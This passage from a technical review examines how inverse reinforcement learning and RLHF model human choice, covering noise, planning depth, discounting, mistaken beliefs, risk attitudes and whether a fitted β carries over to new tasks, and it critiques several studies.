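Some of the best human evidence comes from board games. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied four-in-a-row, a game simpler than chess that still rewards thinking several moves ahead. They modelled players as searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions, with separate parameters for noise, lapses and overlooked features of the board. Stronger players planned further ahead, and players planned further when they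 had more time per move. The effect of time suggests that the fitted depth does reflect planning, since people should be able to plan further when they have longer to think. The model can still be improved, and *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* estimates the noise ceiling for the same game to find out what the model misses.

Beginners seem to plan very little. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied over 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. Their model of a first-time player looks one step ahead, scores each resulting position by how far it advances the player's goal or blocks the opponent's, and then chooses by softmax. It explained 81% of the variation in people's estimates of who would win a game, about as much as any model could given how much people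 disagreed. A version that looked about five steps ahead explained 65%. People made these estimates before playing, but Collins and colleagues report that the one-step model also generally captures how beginners move. The model still uses a softmax, but over values very different from the optimal Q.

To tell short foresight from noise, an experimenter needs problems in which a short plan leads to one particular mistake. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes such puzzles, in which people trace a path on a phone screen to collect gems without visiting any point twice. Heading for the nearest gem each time solves some of the puzzles, but in others it leads to a dead end, and the player has to plan up to eight gems ahead. The wrong paths people take are better evidence of short foresight than a drop in success on the deeper puzzles, because longer calculations may also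 be noisier. A short-sighted player should keep running into the dead end that the nearest-gem rule leads to, while random errors should be spread over many wrong paths.

### Pedestrians and drivers in real time

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let planning depth change from moment to moment. They used data from two simulators. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads with moving cars. In the other, 47 people tried to overtake every car on a three-lane highway before their fuel ran out. Both tasks had five possible actions at each step, including doing nothing.

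For each person, Kim and colleagues learned one reward function and four planners that shared it. The planners looked 2 to 10 steps ahead in the crossing task and 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) on the highway. Another network then weighted the planners according to the situation:

P(a | s) = Σ_h p(h | s) π_h(a | s)

where π_h is the policy of the planner with depth h and p(h | s) is its weight in state s. The main comparison was with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes noisy-rational planning over the full horizon. The table shows how well each model predicted the same people's actions on maps and traffic scenarios left out of its training.

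| Model | Crossing: accuracy | Crossing: loss | Highway: accuracy | Highway: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 20% | 1.61 | 20% | 1.61 |
| Standard method, full horizon | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
| Four depths, weights fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 1.66 | 67.5% | 1.74 |
| Four depths, weights change with the state | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
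| Simple rule based on time to collision | 48.5% | 1.17 | 79.4% | 0.67 |
| Network that copies actions, no reward | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |

The new model ranks the person's actual action first more often than the standard method does, with accuracy about ten points higher in the crossing task and nine points higher on the highway. But its probabilities are poor. Its loss is barely better than that of uniform guessing, because it is far too confident when it is wrong. The collision rule is much less accurate in the crossing task but has a clearly better loss. On the highway, drivers did nothing on 79.4% of steps, so always predicting "do nothing" would be more accurate than every reward-learning model in the table.

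The standard method's loss of 15.67 means that it typically gave the person's action a probability of about one in six million. A lapse rate would remove most of this loss. Suppose we keep only each model's most probable action, give it a probability equal to the model's accuracy, and share the rest equally among the other four actions. The loss in the crossing task is then 1.31 for the standard method and 1.14 for the new model, and on the highway it is 1.17 and 0.99. These losses are slightly too low because the lapse rate is set from the test data. The new model's loss is still lower, but by less than 0.2 in both tasks, compared with the original gap of 14 in the crossing task. A standard model with a fitted β or lapse rate would have been the fairest comparison, but Kim and colleagues did not include one.

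It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from planning depth. In the crossing task, most of the gain in accuracy came from using a single limited depth, and letting the weights change with the state added another three points over fixing them for each episode. On the highway, averaging the four planners with equal weights lowered the loss from 2.68 to about 1.56, and state-dependent weights lowered it only slightly further, to about 1.47 in the same training runs. Averaging several overconfident models usually helps, however they differ. A useful control would be to average four planners of the same depth, trained from different random starts.

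The inferred depth is hard to interpret. Each planner has a learned estimate of the value beyond its horizon, and Kim and colleagues show that if this estimate were exact, changing the depth would not change, on average, how the planner judges an action. They also acknowledge that noise that changes near a vehicle could look like a change in depth. In the crossing task, they report that more anxious people varied their depth less, with a correlation of −0.30. But with the weights that predicted new episodes best, the correlation was only −0.08. Training the weights for much longer strengthened it to −0.34 but made the predictions considerably worse. If the weights measured foresight well, the better-predicting version should show the link more clearly.

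Kim and colleagues suggest changing people's foresight directly, for example through time pressure. They also mention earlier work on Google Maps in which a ten-step horizon predicted routes at least as well as an unlimited one. This is stronger evidence that a short horizon can be adequate than that people use one, because a distant turning may rarely affect the best choice at the next junction.

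### Impatience

An impatient person gives less weight to later rewards, which the likelihood represents with a lower discount factor γ. This resembles a short horizon, but Kim and colleagues prove that no discount factor between 0 and 1 can reproduce a cut-off, because a discounted reward always keeps some weight. A large enough prize beyond the horizon will therefore attract an impatient person, but not someone who ignores everything past that point.

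Many psychologists and economists use hyperbolic discounting instead, in which a reward of r after t days is worth r / (1 + kt). With k = 1, someone prefers 6 points in eleven days to 5 points in ten days (0.50 against 0.45), but prefers 5 points today to 6 points tomorrow (5 against 3). If most people switch this way, neither noise nor a fixed γ can be the reason. With a fixed γ, adding ten days to both delays multiplies both values by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

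Estimates of impatience from ordinary behaviour depend heavily on the rest of the model. Hausman and McFadden's estimate, for example, fell by two thirds when they excluded households without a clothes dryer. People's patience had not changed, so at least one of the two estimates must reflect a fault in the model.

### Wrong beliefs about how the world works

A person can also plan far ahead and be patient but have the wrong idea of what their actions do. The likelihood then uses the transition probabilities the person believes in, T̂, in place of the true ones:

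Q̃(s, a) = Σ_s′ T̂(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′))

where Ṽ is the value of the next state under the same beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, fitted this model to 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The reward was known, and the unknowns were up to seven features of the game's physics, such as engine power and speed.

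The players' actions fitted a slower game than the real one. They seemed to underestimate gravity and often hit the ground. Reddy and colleagues then built an assistant that used the slower physics to work out where the player was trying to go, and chose the thruster that would take the craft there in the real game. Players landed more often and crashed less. This is only indirect evidence that players held the fitted beliefs, because the assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft might be easier for anyone to fly.

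False beliefs can explain almost as wide a range of behaviour as unknown rewards can. If the analyst sees only one task, any behaviour makes sense for a player who believes that every button leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore used nine landing sites, so that one set of beliefs had to explain attempts to reach all of them. They also point out that people might know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too hard. Slow reactions could produce a similar pattern, since a player who responds late handles the craft as if it moved more slowly.

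A more direct test would be to pause the game and ask the player where the craft will be in one second. A player who misunderstands the physics should err in a consistent direction, whereas one who understands it but presses the wrong keys should be about right. The test isn't perfect, because some people may steer better than they can predict.

### Overlooked obstacles and missing records

People may have accurate beliefs about ice, for example, and fail to notice the ice in front of them. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that a driver picks a set of objects C to consider at the start of a trip and then plans as if nothing else existed. The analyst does not observe C, so the likelihood of a trip averages over the possibilities:

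P(trip) = Σ_C P(C | s₁) × Π_t π_C(a_t | s_t)

Here π_C is the best policy for a world that contains only the objects in C. Drivers are more likely to pick a set that leads to a good plan and contains few objects, but they can also habitually notice or ignore a certain kind of object. As in the policy distribution of Laidlaw and Dragan, errors within a trip are correlated, because a driver who ignores the ice at the first bend also ignores it at the second.

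Banerjee and colleagues use a small example to show how standard inverse reinforcement learning can fail here. A simulated driver heads for a goal worth 100 points. The driver loses 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carries no penalty but makes the car slide sideways 40% of the time. The driver tends to ignore ice, and crosses two icy patches between cones about equally often. The researchers gave the standard model the true rewards and let it fit β as well as a rate of random choice, a discount factor and bonus rewards for driving on ice. Even the best-fitting version was noisier than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It crossed the first patch but mostly avoided the second.

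This result shows that a plausible and fairly flexible reward may fail to account for an attention bias. It doesn't prove that no reward function could reproduce the behaviour, because the researchers tried only two kinds of bonus. If the analyst can give every action in every square its own reward, the log-policy trick described earlier will match how often the driver takes each action there. But such a reward is useless for understanding what the driver wants, and in general it still doesn't capture how errors within a trip are connected.

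The drivers in this study were all simulated, including 215 that Banerjee and colleagues later tested in scenes from real traffic. Earlier experiments by Mark Ho and colleagues support the underlying idea in humans, but on simpler planning tasks. Some biases were hard to recover even in simulation. A tendency to ignore parked cars had little effect on their driving, because hitting one carried such a large penalty that the simulated drivers usually noticed them anyway. With real people, an experimenter could make the ice flash on some trips. If errors on ice then disappear while other errors continue, inattention is a better explanation than noise.

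The analyst can also be the one missing information. Suppose the motorway is worth 10 and the river road 9, but a jam blocks the motorway on 27% of days and the radio announces it. A commuter who listens to the radio and never makes a mistake takes the river road on 27% of days. An analyst who doesn't know about the jams mistakes these trips for errors, and their rate matches what the softmax predicts at β = 1. The analyst could correct this by comparing the trips with the radio's traffic reports, but not by using a better model of human bias.

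### Avoiding a gamble

The standard model values a gamble at its average reward, but people often prefer a safe option with a slightly lower average. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, compared the standard likelihood with one based on cumulative prospect theory, which distorts both rewards and probabilities. A gain of x feels like x^a and a loss of x like −λx^b. A probability p of the best gain counts as

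w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

and losses have a similar curve with its own parameter. With a and c below 1, each extra point of gain matters less than the last, and small probabilities count for more than they should. A softmax then turns the distorted values into choices, so the model has six parameters where the standard one has only β.

In a survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. Most said they would stop whether the light was 95% or 5% likely to turn red, although accelerating had the better average outcome at 5%. In another task, 50 people chose between two towers to build with a robot. One tower earned 20 points for certain, and the other earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time. A large majority chose the safe tower, although the risky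 one was worth 21 points on average.

The standard model can't put either majority above 50%, and the prospect-theory model fitted both much better. But Kwon and colleagues scored the models on the same group choices they had fitted them to. A choice between two options produces only one percentage, and the prospect-theory model's six parameters can match almost any value. In simulations, it also fitted drivers who accelerated when they should have stopped, which shows how flexible it is. The study is good evidence that the standard model was missing something, but much weaker evidence that prospect theory supplies it.

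The usual version of prospect theory wrongly predicts that people will choose the risky tower. With the values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 (a = 0.88 and c = 0.61), the safe tower has a subjective value of 14.0 and the risky one 15.7, because the theory weights the 20% chance as 26%. Explaining the choices requires reducing or dropping this distortion. With undistorted probabilities, the risky tower's subjective value is only 12.0.

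A slightly mistaken belief would also explain the choice of tower. The risky tower is better on average only if it stands more than 19% of the time (20/105), and participants had to judge this from five videos, one of which showed it standing. Someone who put the chance at 18% would be right to build the safe tower. In the driving survey, some people may refuse to run a red light, whatever the fines. When the average rewards were far apart, people chose the better option on 93% of trials, so they had evidently understood the task. But when the averages are nearly equal, a slight dislike of risk or a small misjudgement is enough to make most people choose the worse option.

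Varying the chance of success, and telling people what it is, would separate risk attitudes from noise. Someone who cares only about average points should switch to the risky tower when that chance reaches 19%, and someone with a = 0.88 and undistorted probabilities should switch at 23%. The chance at which a person switches measures their attitude to risk, and how gradually they switch measures β.

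The cause of people's choices may not matter much if a robot only has to predict them. Kwon and colleagues had ten people build towers with a robot arm that tried to pick up the cups its partner did not need. Participants built the safe tower on 75% of trials, and the work went faster when the robot used the prospect-theory model. A robot that had learned only that most people build the safe tower might have done equally well.

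### Five explanations for one fork

These explanations are easy to confuse when the analyst has data from only one kind of situation. Suppose a commuter reaches a fork where the left road pays 3 points at once, and the right road pays 1 point at once and a bonus of 5 points three steps later. The right road is better by 3 points, but the commuter takes it on only 60% of trips. At least five models fit this perfectly:

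- The commuter values both roads correctly but is very noisy, with β = 0.14.
- The commuter has a β of 1 but is impatient, with γ = 0.78.
- The commuter has a β of 1 but looks only one step ahead on 42% of trips.
- The commuter has a β of 1 but overlooks the bonus on 42% of trips.
- The commuter has a β of 1 but thinks there is only a 48% chance of getting the bonus.

Changing the fork makes the models disagree. The table shows how often each one predicts that the commuter will take the right road.

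| Explanation | Original fork | Right road pays all 6 points at once | Bonus is 50 points | Bonus is one step away | Bonus flashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60% | 60% | almost 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Impatience | 60% | 95% | almost 100% | 87% | 60% |
| Short horizon | 60% | 95% | 63% | 95% | 60% |
| Overlooked bonus | 60% | 95% | 63% | 60% | 95% |
| Doubt about the bonus | 60% | 95% | almost 100% | 60% | 60% |

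The second column of predictions is a useful control because the commuter doesn't need to plan, wait or trust there, only to choose. A commuter who still takes the better road on only 60% of trips is probably just noisy. Choices at the fork can't separate doubt about the bonus from a dislike of risk, because a commuter who thinks the bonus is uncertain may discount it for either reason. Telling commuters the chance of getting the bonus would help separate the two.

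To separate impatience from a short horizon, an experimenter could build the fork into a driving game. Participants would practise both roads until they could point to the bonus on the map, so they would be unlikely to overlook it. They would then make ten trips with a bonus of 50 points, mixed with ten trips with a bonus of 5, and be paid in proportion to their points. The impatient commuter should turn right on almost every 50-point trip. The short-sighted one should turn left on three or four of those ten trips, and has only about a 1% chance of turning right on all of them. Three or four left turns would be hard to explain as lapses, though a single one might be a lapse.

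The main risk in this design is that a 50-point bonus may make people look further ahead. A short-sighted commuter would then respond to the large bonus much as an impatient one does. Moving the 5-point bonus to different distances avoids this problem. Impatient commuters should choose the right road a little less often with each extra step, whereas short-sighted commuters should change their choices abruptly once the bonus is too far ahead for them to see. But the differences are smaller, so the experimenter would need far more than ten trips.

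## Whether a fitted model carries over to new tasks and instructions

An experimenter who fits β in a driving game with announced points usually wants to use it elsewhere, for example to infer someone's preferences from their real trips. The experimenter puts the fitted value into the likelihood for the new data. This works only if the person is as noisy on the road as in the game, and the noisy-rational model's fifth claim implies that they are.

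The two tasks also need a common unit of reward, but nobody knows how to convert a pleasant view into points. Ghosal and colleagues dealt with this by scaling every reward function to the same length, so that β described a person's noise relative to the size of the rewards. With this scaling, someone who cares little about the new task will have a lower β there, even if they are just as careful as before.

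### The same people on different tasks

Psychologists have tested whether noise is a stable trait by giving the same people several tasks. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. In one task, participants learnt which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. In another, they looked for a coin in one of two boxes, and the better box changed without warning. The average noise level, 1/β, was 0.095 in the butterfly task (β of about 10.5) and 0.33 in the box task (β of about 3).

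That difference can make predictions worse than guessing. Suppose one box is worth 0.3 more than the other, on a scale where a coin is worth 1. A β of 10.5 predicts errors on 4% of choices, and a β of 3 predicts errors on 29%. If the true β is 3, an analyst who uses the butterfly value of 10.5 has a log loss of 0.95 on these choices, compared with 0.69 from guessing. This mistake overestimates β, which does more harm when inferring a reward than underestimating it.

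People's noise levels relative to each other carried over better. Eckstein and colleagues found that people who were noisy on one task tended to be noisy on others, though the link was significantly weaker than the strongest one their method could have detected. *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* (Scholz, Waltmann and colleagues, 2024) found correlations of 0.43 to 0.52 between noise levels across three tasks in 93 people aged 12 to 42, but correlations close to zero for learning rates.

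With a correlation of 0.5, knowing someone's noise level on one task reduces the typical error in predicting it on another by only 13%, compared with guessing the group average. The true correlation is probably somewhat stronger, because errors in measuring β weaken the observed one. Participants in both studies also had to learn the values from experience, so some of the fitted noise may come from faults in the model of learning. Tasks where participants are told the points could give better results.

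Whether a fitted model carries over may also depend on the kind of outcome. Scholz and colleagues found that sensitivity to good outcomes in one task correlated at −0.30 with sensitivity to bad outcomes in another. A β fitted to a game about collecting coins may therefore predict poorly how someone avoids accidents.

More flexible models don't necessarily solve this. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) defines transfer error as a model's error on data from a new domain, such as another group of people or another class of lotteries. Machine-learning algorithms did better than economic models within a domain but worse across domains at predicting certainty equivalents, the sure payments that people consider as good as a lottery. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, the economic models' advantage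 appeared specifically when the training and test lotteries differed. These results concern how people value lotteries more than how noisily they choose, but they are a good reason to test any calibrated model on new tasks as well as new people.

### A β for each state or each demonstrator

If β varies, one option is to estimate how. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* lets it depend on the state:

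P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ_s β(s) r(s))

where the sum covers the states along the path ξ, and both β(s) and r(s) are weighted sums of the same features. With data from one person, the two sets of weights are interchangeable, because swapping them leaves every prediction unchanged. The paper therefore assumes several people who share one reward but differ in where they are noisy.

Even that isn't enough if β can take any value in any state, because the analyst then can't separate β from the scale of the reward within each state. The analyst has to either restrict β, for example by letting it depend only on traffic and ice, or measure it on tasks where the reward is known.

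Another weakness of the formula is that β(s) multiplies the reward in a state, not the value of the options there. A confusing junction with no reward of its own contributes β(s) × 0, so the model predicts no extra mistakes there, however low β(s) is. Multiplying Q(s, a) by β(s) in the action form would fix this.

The paper also proposes a good test of transfer: fit β(s) while people pursue some goals, then use it to infer a new goal from the first part of a route. But its author, Osher Lerner, did not run the planned experiments and reports only a small simulated example.

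Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, let β vary between people. Each demonstrator i has a precision β_i and a personal error ε_i in how they see the reward:

π_i(a | s) ∝ exp(β_i Q_soft(s, a; r + ε_i))

The method estimates all of these together with the shared reward r, and demonstrators with a higher β_i have more influence on r. In simulated grid worlds with five demonstrators at a time, it earned 30.3% more on average than a standard method that pooled everyone's data.

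Another test of the new method used recordings of a trained program and of human players on two Atari games. The method scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for a similar method without the parameters β_i and ε_i. This is weak evidence about differences between people, because the method treated all the human recordings as one source. Those recordings also had different colours and frame rates from the program's, so the extra parameters may have corrected for the recording equipment as much as for human error.

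An error that everyone makes is still a problem, because we can add any function c to r and subtract it from every ε_i without changing the likelihood. If every driver overestimates the delay at a bridge, the method can infer that they all dislike the bridge. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large values of ε_i, which makes a shared error more likely to end up in r. They acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to recover the true reward. They also used each β_i only on the task that produced it, so it is still unclear whether a careful driver's demonstrations of kitchen tasks deserve extra weight.

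### A β for each judgement

The same person may be reliable on one question and not on the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every judgement its own β. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's comparisons of its answers.) A second language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice, and then

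β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. Horter and colleagues choose both on validation data.

Horter and colleagues' larger test used questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring, in which people rely too much on the first number or idea they see. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer in a set proportion of cases, trained a reward model on these preferences, and used the reward model to train a language model. Before this training, the language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly.

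| Preferences for the biased answer, per preference for the correct one | Correct after training with β = 1 | Correct after training with varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

At three to one, fixing β at other values, or drawing it at random, also gave about 1.7%. To see why, let n_b and n_c be the numbers of preferences for the biased and the correct answer to one question, and β_b and β_c their coefficients. The maximum-likelihood reward favours the biased answer whenever

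n_b β_b > n_c β_c

With one fixed β, the coefficients cancel and the majority answer wins. Against a three-to-one majority, the correct answer wins only if β_b is less than a third of β_c, and against a five-to-one majority, β_b must be less than a fifth of β_c. This probably explains much of the decline down the last column.

The method is closer to a weighted vote than to a model of how people choose. A likelihood should give the two possible answers probabilities that add up to 1, but here β depends on which answer the person picked. For example, if the correct answer is worth 1 more than the other, and β is 0.9 for choosing the correct answer and 0.1 for choosing the other, then the two probabilities are 0.71 and 0.48, which add up to 1.19. We therefore can't compare this method with a softmax on held-out log-likelihood.

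Most of the improvement also depends on the language model that judges the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. A useful control would be to train on the judge's verdicts alone, ignoring the annotators. If that worked just as well, varying β would add little.

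There is some evidence of transfer. A model trained on a separate set of 205 questions answered 44.3% of the larger set's anchoring questions correctly, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. But no real annotators took part, and every question had a right answer. On matters of taste, a judge could mistake an unusual preference for a bias and give it less weight. Horter and colleagues recognise this risk of paternalism and reply that they reinterpret people only where long-running psychological research has found errors. That defence is reasonable for probability puzzles but weaker for personal preferences, such as always taking the scenic road.

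### Showing and doing

A person can behave differently when their purpose changes, even with the same map and points. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked some people to do a task and others to show it to someone else.

In the first experiment, 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. The "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the "show" group earned one if a partner watching them could work out where that goal was. For each of two goals, Ho and colleagues counted how many times in three trials people took the path that made the goal clearest. The "show" group averaged 1.82 times and the "do" group 1.05.

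The second experiment had another 60 participants and a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or lose the participant 2 points. Participants who were demonstrating the task visited more of the safe colours and often walked back and forth over them. On average, they returned to a previously visited square 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those who were just doing the task. Both groups earned about the same number of points.

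Ho and colleagues model showing as choosing a path that would lead an observer to the right reward:

P_show(ξ | r) ∝ P(r | ξ)^α

where P(r | ξ) is the belief of an observer who thinks the person is just doing the task, and α sets how hard the person tries to inform them. This model fitted the "show" group better than the softmax did, even though the softmax could have a lower β. An analyst who fitted only the softmax would probably treat the detours as noise. They would then give less weight to the demonstrations, although these are in fact more informative. In this experiment, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the reward better from showing than from doing.

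A learner shouldn't necessarily assume that people are teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that has to find out whether it may walk on the grass. When the grass is allowed, someone who is just walking chooses equally often between the grass and the pavement, while someone who is teaching always takes the grass. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes they are just walking, it should put the chance that the grass is allowed at one third. If it assumes they are teaching, it should put the chance at zero, which will be badly wrong if they weren't.

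Milli and Dragan prove that the robot and the person do at least as well in each of these cases as in the one below it:

1. The person is showing, and the robot assumes showing.
2. The person is showing, and the robot assumes doing.
3. The person is doing, and the robot assumes doing.
4. The person is doing, and the robot assumes showing.

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds best to the kind of person it assumes. The middle step holds by the assumption that, when the robot expects someone who is just doing the task, someone who is showing the task helps the robot at least as much as someone who isn't trying to help.

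The theorem means that assuming people are just doing the task is safer in the worst case than assuming they are showing how to do it, but it might still be worse on average. For example, if assuming showing scores 5 points higher with people who are showing and 10 points lower with everyone else, it does better on average when more than two thirds of people are showing.

The human data favour assuming that people are doing the task, rather than showing how to do it, more strongly than the theorem does. In demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' second experiment, Milli and Dragan found that the robot guessed the reward slightly better under this assumption even when people were trying to teach, although the difference was not significant. The likely reason is that people differ in how they teach. The doing model fitted better for 89.7% of the "do" group, but the showing model fitted better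 for only 70.0% of the "show" group. In simulations where 30% of teachers behaved like doers, accuracy fell to 90% for the robot that assumed showing but hardly changed for the one that assumed doing. Milli and Dragan point out that this explains only part of why the robot that assumed showing did poorly with real people, so people's teaching must have differed from the model in other ways too.

It is safest to give people the same purpose in the calibration task as in the main task. If they know that a robot will learn from their demonstrations, researchers should tell them so in the calibration task as well.

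### Training people to fit the model

An experimenter can try to change how people answer to fit the model, instead of changing the model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make some participants judge clips by summed reward and others by regret. They used the delivery-van game with which Knox and colleagues had earlier compared the two measures.

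One experiment displayed the relevant totals next to each clip. Another taught people to calculate them and gave feedback on practice answers. A third taught people the rule in the van game, then collected their answers about a spaceship game with different rewards. A fourth changed only the question, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table shows how many answers matched a noiseless version of each rule.

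| What the experimenters changed | Target rule | People per group | Match without the change | Match with the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals on the screen | Summed reward | 39–42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Totals on the screen | Regret | 42–43 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Summed reward | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
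| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question only | Summed reward | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question only | Regret | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The likelihood of the answers under the target rule rose significantly in the first five rows (p < 0.01) and for the summed-reward question (p < 0.05), but not in the other two. In a fifth experiment, which added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, neither new question had a significant effect in the intended direction.

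Unlike training in summed reward, training in regret did not carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. People trained in regret rated the difficulty of focusing at 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2 for people trained in summed reward. They also had less room to improve, since 73% of answers matched regret without any training.

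These groups are very small, and the significance tests treat answers from the same person as independent. In the experiment with training and a single game, the researchers also removed and replaced 9 of 19 people in the control group and 9 of 19 trained in summed reward, but only 1 of 11 trained in regret. The participants who remained in each group may therefore have differed in more than their training.

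A more basic objection is that the answers people are trained to give might fit the model without expressing what they want. The people trained in summed reward had to say which path had the highest score so far, which is a question about arithmetic. Many seem to have followed the rule without believing in it. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better, the group averaged 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the corresponding question about regret.

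I find this objection only partly convincing. People can answer a precise question honestly without thinking that it captures everything they care about. If an algorithm interprets the answers as judgements of summed reward, it helps if people judge summed reward. In the new game, for both rules, the rewards that the algorithm learnt from trained people's answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learnt from untrained people's answers. This suggests that people applied the rule to the new rewards and did not just repeat what they had learnt about vans.

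But the experimenters had announced those rewards too. Adding up points on a screen is much easier than adding up one's own feelings about noise, scenery and delay, and training might lead people to ignore whatever is hard to add. To test this, researchers could train one group, ask both that group and an untrained one for their preferences about something they care about, and build a policy from each group's answers. People who had never heard of the rule could then choose which policy to live with.

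### A transfer test

An experimenter can test the fifth claim directly by calibrating on some tasks with known rewards and predicting choices on others. The prediction should compete with two alternatives, a default β that is the same for everyone and a β fitted to the new task itself. Using held-out losses, a simple score has the same form as completeness:

transfer = (default loss − transferred loss) / (default loss − refitted loss)

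A score of 1 means the old β works as well as a new one, and 0 means it works no better than the default. With guessing as the default, the butterfly β scores about −2.8 on the box example.

Changing one factor at a time shows what β depends on. In the driving game, each person could play a basic version and then several variants in random order.

| Change from the basic version | Prediction if one β holds | Likely reason if it fails |
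|---|---|---|
| None, but on another day | Same error rate | Practice, tiredness or mood |
| New map and pictures, same value gaps | Same error rate | Familiarity with the old map |
| All points ten times as large, same total pay | Almost no errors | People respond to relative size or to money |
| Half as much time per move | Same error rate | Time pressure |
| Bonus depends on what a watcher learns | Same choices | People are showing |
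| Comparing two routes instead of driving them | Same error rate | The controls add noise |

The repeat on another day is essential, because if a person's β changes even when the task stays the same, we can't expect it to carry over to a new task. With 100 choices per version and a value gap of 2, a statistical test would detect a fall in β from 1 to 0.5 in about three quarters of individuals, and a much smaller change in the group average. The last version should change several things at once, because time pressure, for example, might matter little on a familiar map but a great deal on a new one.

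The calibration task and the target task should match, as far as possible, on any factor that changes β. Even then, we have to assume that a model fitted to choices made for announced points also holds when people pursue what they want for themselves, because there is no known reward to test it against in that case.

The analyst can allow for this by using the range of βs from the test rather than a single value. In the earlier example of nine motorway trips and one hill-road trip, assuming a β of 4 reversed the conclusion. If βs of 0.25, 1 and 4 are equally plausible, averaging the likelihoods gives odds of about 17 to 1 in favour of the commuter's true values, even with the β of 4 included.

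## Whether a better-fitting model recovers a better reward

Most of the comparisons so far score a likelihood by how well it predicts people's choices. Inferring what a person values also requires the likelihood to distinguish one candidate reward from another, and a likelihood can predict choices as well as possible without distinguishing them at all.

Suppose the motorway is worth 10 to a commuter and the river road 9, and the commuter takes the motorway on 60 of 100 trips. An observer knows that the values are 10 and 9 but not which is which, and starts at even odds. The table compares four likelihoods. The last one adds a habit term h to the softmax and fits it to the trips:

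P(motorway) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βΔ + h)))

where Δ is the motorway's value minus the river road's.

| Likelihood | Loss, given the true reward | Probability of the true reward after 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.713 | almost 100% |
| Softmax, β = 0.41 | 0.673 | 99.97% |
| Softmax, β = 1, with a fitted habit term | 0.673 | 50% |

The softmax with β = 1 predicts worse than guessing, yet fitting it recovers the right order. Adding the habit term brings the predictions up to the noise ceiling, but the fit then can't show which order is right, because the model predicts the same 60% under the true reward with h = −0.59 as under the reversed reward with h = 1.41. This is a small example of the problem of inferring a reward when the planner is also unknown. If calibration tasks had already fixed h at −0.59, fitting the same model would give strong evidence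 for the right order.

How well a model recovers the reward depends on how fast the likelihood falls as the assumed reward moves away from the true one, and the loss does not measure that.

### A bound on the reward error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a model of a person has to be for the inferred reward to be accurate. They describe the reward by parameters θ, and the algorithm picks the value θ̃ that makes the demonstrations most likely. The error in the reward is the squared distance from the true parameters, ‖θ̃ − θ*‖². The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true policy π* and the assumed policy π̃:

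D(s) = Σ_a π*(a | s) log(π*(a | s) / π̃(a | s))

This is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the noise ceiling, when averaged over the states the person visits and computed with the true reward in both policies. It is 0.04 for the softmax with β = 1 in the table.

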